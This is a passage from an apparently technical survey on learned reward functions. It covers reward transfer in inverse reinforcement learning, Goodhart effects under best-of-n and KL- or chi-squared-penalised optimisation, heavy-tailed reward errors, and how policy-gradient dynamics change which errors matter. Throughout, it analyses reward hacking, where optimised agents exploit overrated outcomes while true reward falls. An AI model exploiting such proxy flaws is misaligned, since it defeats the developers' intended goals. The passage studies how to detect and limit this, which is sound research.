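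This use of rewards also explains why EPIC takes account of transitions that cannot happen in the training environment, which looked like a flaw in the last section. Gleave and colleagues include them deliberately because they may become possible in deployment. STARC ignores these transitions, which makes it more accurate for the original environment but unable to detect errors that would show up only in a different one.

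### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Most of the theory on reusing rewards concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Even unlimited demonstrations leave some of the reward undetermined. For two standard models of an expert who acts almost optimally but with some randomness, the demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. These changes to the reward are harmless in the environment where the expert acted.

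In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that S′-redistribution can become harmful when the transition probabilities change, and shaping can become harmful when the discount rate changes. In either case, two rewards can both fit the demonstrations and yet be as far apart in the new setting as a STARC distance allows. This is true however small the change is, and even if the transition probabilities change in only one state.

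In the earlier traffic-light example, crossing the bridge is truly worth −4 and the light is green 75% of the time. A learned reward of 996 for green and −3,004 for red also averages −4, so it fits the expert's behaviour as well as the true reward does. If the light is green only 74% of the time, the learned average falls to −44, and the agent will go a long way round to avoid the bridge. At 76%, the average rises to +36, and the agent will cross the bridge just to collect the reward.

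Shaping can do similar damage when the discount rate changes. In the route example, the true rewards are 0 and then 1 on the longer route, and 0.5 on the direct route. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −100 at the middle state, the learned rewards on the longer route are −90 and 101. Their discounted sum is −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9, which matches the true return. If γ changes to 0.89 and the learned rewards stay the same, the sum falls to −0.11, so the agent takes the direct route and gets 0.5 instead of 0.89.

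Ng and colleagues proved that shaping stays harmless when the transition probabilities change, provided the reward depends on the next state. But many methods learn a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose such a method learns the earlier shaped reward of 9 for setting out on the longer route, and a diversion then sends that route straight to the end. The agent still collects 9 for setting out but never reaches the move that would have subtracted 9. It therefore chooses the longer route, whose true value is now 0, over one worth 0.5.

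A mistake about the original environment can cause the same kind of error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study methods that interpret demonstrations using slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly wrong discount rate. They prove that, however small the mistake, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below half the maximum. A developer who thinks the light is green 75% of the time when the true figure is 74% could therefore infer a badly wrong reward even if the environment never changes.

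These theorems describe the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, and a learning method might not choose that one. They also allow rewards of any size. If the developer knows that every reward lies between −20 and 20, the values for green and red can differ by at most 40, and a change of one percentage point can shift the average by at most 0.4. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

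### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out many of the rewards that fit demonstrations from the first. If the bridge's light is green 75% of the time in one town and 50% in another, a reward of 996 for green and −3,004 for red averages −4 in the first town but −1,004 in the second. An expert who crosses equally readily in both towns cannot have that reward.

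In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy has a regret of at most ε in each of them. Earlier work had shown that two experts with the same reward can be enough for exact transfer to any environment, if the experts' environments differ in the right way and the developer knows both experts' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition on the experts' environments is not enough when the developer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

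Their counterexample has two states, with true rewards of 1 and 0. In the first environment the expert's actions have no effect on the next state, and in the second a single action has a very slight effect. The two environments satisfy the condition for exact transfer however slight that effect is. But both experts act almost at random, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter more, an agent trained on the reversed reward favours the state with a true reward of 0.

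What matters is how different the environments are. Demonstrations from one environment leave the reward free to vary in certain directions, and demonstrations from two leave free only the directions that both share. If the two sets of directions are nearly parallel, a small uncertainty about each expert leaves a large uncertainty about the reward, just as it is hard to tell exactly where two nearly parallel lines cross. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle θ and prove that the learned reward is ε-transferable to every environment with

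ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)).

Here ε̂ is the largest amount by which either expert falls short of optimal behaviour under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving sin(θ/2) makes the guarantee four times weaker.

Researchers learned rewards from two experts on a windy grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. They varied the chance that the wind pushed the agent off course from 1% to 100%, then tested the rewards in a south wind and in still air with the effects of the actions switched around. The rewards transferred better when the original winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different.

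Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer from a single expert only to environments similar to the expert's own. This is consistent with the theorem that an arbitrarily small change can do the greatest possible damage, because they assume a limit on how far apart the possible rewards can be.

The guarantees are weak in practice. For a common model of the expert, the bound includes the factor e raised to the power 2R/(τ(1−γ)), where R is the largest possible reward, τ measures how random the expert's choices are, and γ is the discount factor. If R and τ are equal and γ = 0.9, that factor is about 485 million. The researchers acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The proofs also require experts who sometimes choose worse actions, because the frequency of those choices indicates how much worse the actions are. An expert who always takes the best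 action reveals much less about how the other actions compare.

### Measuring relevance over the likely environments

Only positive scaling and potential shaping are harmless in every environment, so a developer who wanted protection in all of them would have to treat almost every error as relevant. But a developer who can describe the likely deployments needs to consider only those. For each one, the developer can find the policy that the learned reward would produce and estimate its regret, then take the largest regret or an average weighted by how common each deployment is.

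Suppose A is unavailable in a share p of deployments and all four outcomes are available in the rest. Learned reward 3 then has an average regret of 2(1 − p), and learned reward 6 has an average regret of 6p. Learned reward 6 is better on average when p is less than 1/4, even though its Pearson distance from the true reward is 0.81, compared with 0.17 for learned reward 3. A designer who cares most about the worst deployment would choose learned reward 3, because its regret is never more than 2.

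This approach requires a list of environments, a way to find good policies in each, and some evidence about the true value of the outcomes the agent would choose there. An agent that always takes A produces no evidence about the value of B and C, so people have to compare B and C before A disappears.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to collect such evidence. Their method asks an expert to demonstrate the task in one environment at a time, chosen from a fixed list. It first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks whichever environment should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter in at least one listed environment. They prove that, after the first phase, the largest regret in any listed environment falls roughly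 in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects how long the first phase takes but not this rate.

For environments outside the list, the bound on regret has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that cannot be learned from any listed environment. Reducing this term requires a better list, not more demonstrations.

The researchers tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from ten environments, then measured its largest regret over 1,000 other environments. In one set of trials, the ten environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the other, some were much more unusual than the rest.

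| Method | Largest regret (× 100), evenly varied list | Largest regret (× 100), unevenly varied list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-phase choice of environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With an evenly varied list, the variety of environments mattered far more than the order of the demonstrations. A reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's policy, even though people usually learn a reward because they expect it to transfer better than a policy.

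The most informative environments need not resemble likely deployments. In a second test, with 100 random mazes, a version of the method without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of that kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same.

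The problem is narrower still if the designer knows exactly which environment comes next. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of moving from a source environment to a known target. The obvious way is to infer the reward first and then use it to find a policy for the target. The other is to solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this removes the first-order effect of errors made in the source environment, so when those errors are small, their remaining effect shrinks faster than the errors do. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this result. According to Villin and colleagues, the method's guarantees require the source data to cover the situations that arise in the target.

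The guarantees of Villin and colleagues hold only for problems that have finitely many states and whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. They also require the expert to be optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. The method finds a separate policy for each environment on the list, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long.

A designer's description of the deployments can also be wrong. In the simplified cliff example, a designer who expects the chance of falling to stay below 20% would correctly treat the halved penalty as harmless over that range. If the chance turns out to be 40%, the agent loses 0.6 on every trip, and tests within the expected range would not have revealed this loss.

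## How does stronger optimisation change which errors matter?

Even in an unchanged environment, a harmless error can become harmful if the agent optimises the learned reward harder. Light optimisation leaves the agent's behaviour close to where it started, so rare outcomes stay rare and errors in their rewards do almost no harm. Stronger optimisation moves the agent towards the outcomes with the highest learned reward, some of which rank high only because of an error. This is one source of the distribution shift that Fluri and colleagues blame for large regret when the learned reward has low error.

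The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2023. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

### Best-of-n sampling

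In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. There is no further training, so n alone sets the strength of optimisation.

Take learned reward 4 from the four-outcome example, which scores A, B, C and D at 10, 8, 2 and 11 when their true rewards are 10, 8, 2 and 0. Suppose the reference policy, from which the software samples, produces A, B and C with probability 0.33 each and D with probability 0.01. With n = 4, the chance that no D appears is 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so the software returns D 3.9% of the time. It returns A if there is at least one A and no D. That has probability 0.99⁴ − 0.66⁴ = 0.771, since 0.66 is the chance that a single response is B or C. In the same way, B has probability 0.66⁴ − 0.33⁴ = 0.178 and C has probability 0.33⁴ = 0.012. The expected true reward is

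0.771 × 10 + 0.178 × 8 + 0.012 × 2 + 0.039 × 0 = 9.2.

| n | Chance of returning D | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 4% | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 15% | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 47% | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 256 | 92% | 10.9 | 0.8 |

The learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at n = 6 and then falls almost to zero. At first, the extra samples mostly replace B and C with A. Once the software almost always has an A to choose from, further samples can only replace it with D.

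Stronger optimisation can also reverse which of two learned rewards is better. Learned reward 3, which swaps the scores of A and B, gives an expected true reward of 8.3 at n = 4, which settles at 8 as n grows. Learned reward 4 is therefore better from n = 2 to n = 22 and worse from n = 23 onwards, so a developer can't tell which error matters more without knowing n.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose score lies at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

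V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows, and at n = 64 about half of it falls on the top 1% of scores. If two reward models differ only in the top share δ of scores, their results differ by at most the range of true rewards times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is roughly nδ when nδ is small. A flaw in the top δ therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. In the example, δ is 0.01, and the software returns D 63% of the time at n = 100.

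Gui and colleagues also prove that V has no more turning points than Q. For learned reward 4, Q rises from 2 to 8 to 10 and then drops to 0, so V can turn only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger theorem, that V turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but this has counterexamples. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of scores, 10 for the next 49%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 10 for the top 0.01%. The expected true reward is then 9.3 at n = 6, 0.6 at n = 500 and 9.9 at n = 50,000. A developer who sees the true reward start to rise or fall therefore can't be sure that it will continue to do so.

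To see how often real reward models have such flaws, Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were on a programming benchmark. One reward model there did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others made the results worse as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Sets of 32 responses cannot show what would happen at n = 1,000, and the researchers warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the set.

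### Policies that only lean towards high reward

An agent that only leans towards high reward still chooses low-ranked outcomes sometimes, so errors at the bottom of the ranking cost it something. Suppose the agent picks each of the four outcomes with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. If the learned reward swaps the scores of two outcomes whose true rewards are a and b, the agent loses

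(a − b)(e^(a/τ) − e^(b/τ)) / Z

compared with the same kind of agent using the true reward. Z is the sum of exp(reward/τ) over all four outcomes. With τ = 2, Z is e⁵ + e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰ = 206.7. Swapping C and D, as learned reward 2 does, costs 2 × (2.718 − 1)/206.7 = 0.017. Swapping A and B, as learned reward 3 does, costs 2 × (148.4 − 54.6)/206.7 = 0.91.

| Strength of optimisation | Cost of swapping C and D | Cost of swapping A and B |
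| --- | --- | --- |
| None (all outcomes equally likely) | 0 | 0 |
| τ = 10 | 0.062 | 0.14 |
| τ = 2 | 0.017 | 0.91 |
| Always takes the top outcome | 0 | 2 |

The harm from the top swap rises steadily as optimisation gets stronger. The harm from the bottom swap rises at first, because the agent begins to act on its scores, and then falls, because the agent stops choosing either of the swapped outcomes. At τ = 10 the top swap does about twice as much harm as the bottom one, and at τ = 2 it does about 55 times as much. Accuracy across the whole range therefore matters more to a developer who plans to optimise lightly.

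### Why true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of visitations to explain why the true return can rise and then fall in problems with many steps. If the angle θ between the arrows for the true and learned rewards is less than 90°, and the agent starts from a policy with room to change in every direction, moving along the learned arrow also raises the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid of possible visitations and can no longer follow the arrow exactly. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the learned return, which may lower the true return.

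Suppose an agent gets two kinds of request equally often, and accepts the first kind with probability x and the second with probability y. Accepting a request of the first kind is worth 1 under both the true and learned rewards. Accepting one of the second kind is worth −0.5 under the true reward but +0.5 under the learned reward. The true reward vector (1, −0.5) and the learned reward vector (1, 0.5) are therefore about 53° apart. The agent starts with x = y = 0.5, and training moves it in the direction of the learned vector, raising x twice as fast as y.

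| Stage | x | y | Learned return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the first stage, the gain from accepting more good requests outweighs the harm from accepting more bad ones. Once x reaches 1, the agent can raise its learned return only by accepting more bad requests. The error on bad requests was there from the start, but the true return starts to fall only at this point.

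Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true return can fall. If the next move makes an angle φ with the learned arrow, the learned return rises by cos φ times the arrow's length for each unit of distance moved. The true arrow could be up to θ away from the learned one, so its angle with the move could be as large as φ + θ. If φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ, the move might lower the true return. The rule therefore stops training when the gain in learned return per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the learned arrow. In the example, the arrow's length is 1.118 and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.894. The learned return rises by 1.118 per unit of distance in the first stage and 0.5 in the second, so the rule stops training after the first stage, at a true return of 0.625, just before the true return starts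 to fall.

Many training methods roughly follow steepest ascent, where the gain in learned reward per unit of distance can only shrink as training goes on. Later steps are therefore riskier than earlier ones, and more training makes a fall in true reward more likely.

The researchers tested this in grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They built each learned reward by blending the true reward with a second random one, then optimised for it with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

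The rule can sacrifice reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ, including those under which more training would help. If requests of the second kind were really worth +0.5, stopping early would lose 0.125 for no benefit. The developer also has to supply an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger.

### Correlation under a reference policy

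Another way to prevent a fall is to keep the agent close to a policy under which the learned reward is known to be reasonable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of ρ > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They measure how far a new policy π moves from the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence

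χ² = Σ η(s, a)² / η_ref(s, a) − 1,

where η and η_ref are the two policies' visitations, scaled to add up to 1. They prove that

(gain in true return)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in learned return)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under it.

If both rewards are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the learned reward equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a leftover error, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and the error is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average of this error by at most √χ², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Any rise in learned return beyond √((1 − ρ²)χ²) must therefore come from the true reward.

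Under the reference policy from the best-of-n example, D is so rare that learned reward 4 has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward. The next table compares the bound with what happens as n grows.

| n | χ² | Least change in true reward the bound allows | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.05 | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| 16 | 3.4 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| 64 | 22 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| 256 | 84 | −6.0 | −5.8 |

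Up to n = 16, the bound guarantees an improvement despite the error on D. Above that, the bound fits closely, because most of the divergence comes from D, which is also where the error is. But the guarantee depends on knowing ρ. A developer who estimates ρ from 100 responses has a 37% chance of never seeing D, in which case the estimate would be 1 and the bound would appear to allow unlimited optimisation.

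Developers who train language models on a reward model usually penalise Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of χ². KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) under the new policy, and it penalises a shift towards rare outcomes much less than χ² does. If the agent produces D half the time, D adds 2.0 to the KL divergence and 25 to χ². If D's reference probability were one in a million instead of one in 100, it would add 6.6 to the KL divergence and 250,000 to χ².

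It also matters whether the penalty applies to actions or to visitations. An agent can stay close to the reference policy at every step and end up in very different states, because small differences add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the learned reward puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gets one score for a whole response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

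The researchers compared these penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best in each case.

| Policy | Traffic control (× 1,000) | Pandemic response | Insulin treatment (× 1,000) | Language model | Small gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
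| Trained with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on visitations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

In every environment, the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the reference policy, but training with no penalty made the agent much worse than that policy. The χ² penalty on visitations helped most in insulin treatment, where the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs, and the experiment used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Choosing the best penalty strength also required measuring the true return, which a developer normally can't do as freely.

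*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops the penalty and trains the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the learned one. Like the stopping rule, this method protects the agent only if the true reward is among the rewards considered.

### What coverage guarantees for best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what best-of-n can guarantee when the developer knows only the reward model's root-mean-square error, m, on responses from the reference policy. Their answer depends on coverage, C, which measures how much more often a good policy produces its responses than the reference policy does. For a policy that always produces A in the example, C is 1/0.33, or about 3. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that

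regret ≤ R_max · C · log(R_max/m)/n + √n · m,

where R_max is the largest possible reward.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows, because best-of-n can return a response up to n times as often as the reference policy does. The average squared error on the returned responses can therefore be up to n · m², and the average error up to √n · m. For learned reward 4, m = √(0.01 × 11²) = 1.1, so at n = 64 the upper bound on the average error is 8.8. The actual average error is 0.47 × 11 = 5.2.

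The best n balances the two terms, and the guarantee then shrinks in proportion to m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues show that a better method can achieve a guarantee proportional to m itself. If a developer cuts the reward model's error to an eighth, the guarantee for best-of-n falls only to about a quarter, while the better method's falls to an eighth. Best-of-n can match the better rate if the reference policy covers every response of the good policy well, not just the average one, but it still needs the right n.

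An alternative to best-of-n applies a χ² penalty when choosing among sampled responses. It weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and ignores responses below the threshold, so a slightly higher score gives a rare response only a slightly higher weight. With learned reward 4 and a penalty weight of 2, the method would return A about 65% of the time, B 32% and D 2.5%, for an expected true reward of 9.1. The software has to sample enough responses to get close to these figures, but sampling more barely changes them. Best-of-n peaks slightly higher, at 9.2 when n = 6, but a developer who doesn't know where the peak is could easily miss it. In tests on school-level maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the χ² method did not fall.

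### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the four-outcome example, a strong enough KL penalty limits the effect of the error on D. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(learned reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With learned reward 4 and β = 1, the agent produces D about 7% of the time and the expected true reward is 9.1. With β = 0.25, it produces D 62% of the time and the expected true reward falls to 3.8.

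No penalty strength is enough if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high learned return and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true return hardly better than the reference policy's.

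Suppose the reference policy produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and that these scores are high only because of errors. A new policy that raises this probability to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the expected score. For t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it rises to one in 100,000, at a divergence of about 0.0003. As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at 10 or more. If the reference policy's probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 as t grew. A χ² penalty would also block the new policy in the 1/t³ case, because its χ² divergence is about 100,000 for t = 1,000 and keeps growing with t.

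This result shows which policies exist, not which ones training finds, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the learned return and the divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and ordinary model responses, and by searching for text with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would have added only 0.026 to the average reward. They could not search all possible text, so more extreme scores may exist.

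Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if their size doesn't depend on the true reward. When errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. This seems to conflict with the falls in true reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed, but Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there were not independent. In one of their examples, the learned reward is exactly right for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The noise averages zero, yet the highest scores all go to middling responses whose scores the noise happened to raise.

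Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-n when the true reward is bounded. With independent, normally distributed errors, the true reward keeps rising towards its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With power-law tails, it eventually falls back to the average for a single random response. This happens because an error of 1,001 is almost as likely as an error of 1,000, so a score of 1,001 gives almost no evidence of whether the true reward is 0 or 1. Even normally distributed errors can push the true reward below that average if they are largest for the worst responses. In one such simulation, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly and the true reward still fell as n grew.

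Dependence between the true reward and the error has less effect for some distributions than for others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if both are normally distributed and the true reward varies more, selecting for a high learned reward keeps raising the true reward even when the two are correlated. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to accompany low true rewards, the same selection drives the true reward to its minimum.

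*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a method that adapts to these differences by estimating the shape of the tail for each prompt from the scores of the sampled responses, then using that shape to decide how cautiously to select. The method needs no human labels, but you cannot tell from the shape of the score distribution alone whether the top responses are good. Gui and colleagues tested a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, as a predictor of where limiting n would help. It scored 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the top-scoring responses were correct scored 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972. They did not compare either of these last two measures with *Best-of-Tails* itself.

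## How does the training algorithm change which errors matter?

Two learned reward functions can give the same output the highest score and still train very different models, because training moves a language model towards high scores in small steps that depend on what the model already tends to produce. An error can therefore do harm by slowing the model's progress towards the best output, and some errors speed up that progress.

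### How training moves probability

Developers usually train language models by policy gradient, a family of methods that sample outputs, score them with the learned reward and adjust the model slightly to raise the average score. In the simplest version, the model stores one number for each possible output, called its logit, and an output's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The advantage of an output is its learned reward minus the current average. Each logit then changes at the rate

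probability of the output × advantage of the output.

Training makes an output more likely if its reward is above average, but only slowly if the model rarely produces that output. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and the model starts by producing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.6 and 0.39. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.48 − 0.39 = 0.1.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
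| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Bad | 0.39 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.429 |

The mediocre output's logit rises 47 times as fast as the best output's, even though the best output has the larger advantage. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely even while its logit rises. Its probability falls to about 0.03% as the model settles on the mediocre output. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best output's logit rises at a rate of only 0.2 (its advantage) times its tiny probability. If the rates in the table are per unit of training time, the model takes about 17,000 units before it produces the best output half the time.

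If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best output scores above it. The model then produces the best output half the time after about 36 units.

### Benign, beneficial and harmful errors

Shang and colleagues use this rule to classify reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. An error is usually benign if the output's learned reward is below average at the start of training. The average learned reward never falls under exact policy-gradient training, so such an output stays below average and loses probability whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. The exception is an error on the output with the highest true reward, because training should make that output more likely.

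The word "usually" is needed because each score also affects the average. In the example, if the learned reward gives the bad output −2 instead of −1, the average drops and the mediocre output's advantage grows, which lengthens the delay from about 17,000 units to about 26,000. Real language models also share parameters between outputs, so an output with a low score can still gain probability if it closely resembles outputs with high scores.

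Errors on outputs that are improbable at the start are also benign, but only over short training runs. The proof applies only if the starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the model, each extra unit of time divides the threshold by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

An error can help if it lowers the score of a mediocre output that the model is more likely to produce than the best one, as in the 36-unit case. Overrating a bad output can lead to reward hacking if that output then scores higher than the best one, but a smaller error can also do damage. Suppose the middle output in the table is truly worth −1 and the learned reward gives it 0.8. The best output still has the highest learned reward, so an agent that compared all three would choose it. But a model trained by policy gradient would spend most of 17,000 units producing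 the output worth −1. With the true reward, it would have reached the best output in about 36 units.

The theorem behind these last two categories compares training on the true reward with training on a reward that differs only in giving the mediocre output the lowest score. For any delay, however long, if the best output is improbable enough at the start, training on the true reward takes at least that much longer to come close to the highest possible return.

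The proof assumes a single prompt with one best output, one mediocre output with a positive reward, and other outputs that share a single reward of zero or less. It also assumes that the logits change independently and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Finally, the model must already strongly favour the mediocre output when training starts. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the stated conditions require it to start out producing the mediocre output more than 90% of the time and the best output less than about once in a million, which is a more extreme start than the one in the table.

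The guaranteed delay also grows slowly in relative terms. If p is the starting probability of the best output, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and training on the altered reward takes at most a constant times p^(−1). Making the best output ten trillion times rarer therefore raises the ratio of these bounds only tenfold. The ratio of the actual training times can be much larger, as the example shows.

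Shang and colleagues ran simulations with the same rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The policy trained on the true reward first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated there. When the mediocre output scored −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. The rarer the best output was at the start, the larger the difference in training time. The pattern was similar when they estimated the gradient from samples.

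How the model represents the two outputs can make the stall worse or remove it. If the changes that make the mediocre output more likely also make the best one less likely, the stall lasts longer and the model may never reach the best output. If the two outputs are alike, learning one helps the model learn the other. When they are very similar, the model may reach the best output only if the mediocre one earns some reward.

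### Rewarding partly correct answers

When a task has several requirements, a developer can give partial credit for each one or reward only answers that meet them all. Partial credit gives partly correct answers a middling score, which can stall training.

Shang and colleagues tested both reward designs by adding two instructions to each prompt, such as to start the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. One design gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

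When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

The all-or-nothing reward also has a weakness, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every response scores 0. If one response in 10,000 is fully correct, a group of eight contains a correct one less than 0.1% of the time. Shang and colleagues cite work by other researchers in which fully correct answers were almost absent at first. In that work, starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward beat using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. In some of Shang and colleagues' own experiments, one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, but the model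 still learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. A developer therefore cannot choose between the two rewards from the starting probabilities alone.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies were the safest for an agent that finds the optimum. In policy-gradient training, preserving that ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error to be harmless. Giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 changes the ranking but speeds up learning, while multiplying every reward by 0.001 preserves the ranking but makes every logit change a thousand times more slowly. This is consistent with the result for an agent that finds the optimum, which is about the best policy and not how long a particular algorithm takes to approach it.

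A developer can correct a uniform change of scale by taking larger steps. Nearly equal scores on likely outputs are harder to correct, and they can make training slow even when the reward model is accurate. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of these scores by the reward variance, which is the squared advantage averaged over the language model's own outputs. When the variance is close to zero, likely outputs have almost no advantage over one another, and unlikely outputs have little influence because of their low probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in true reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold.

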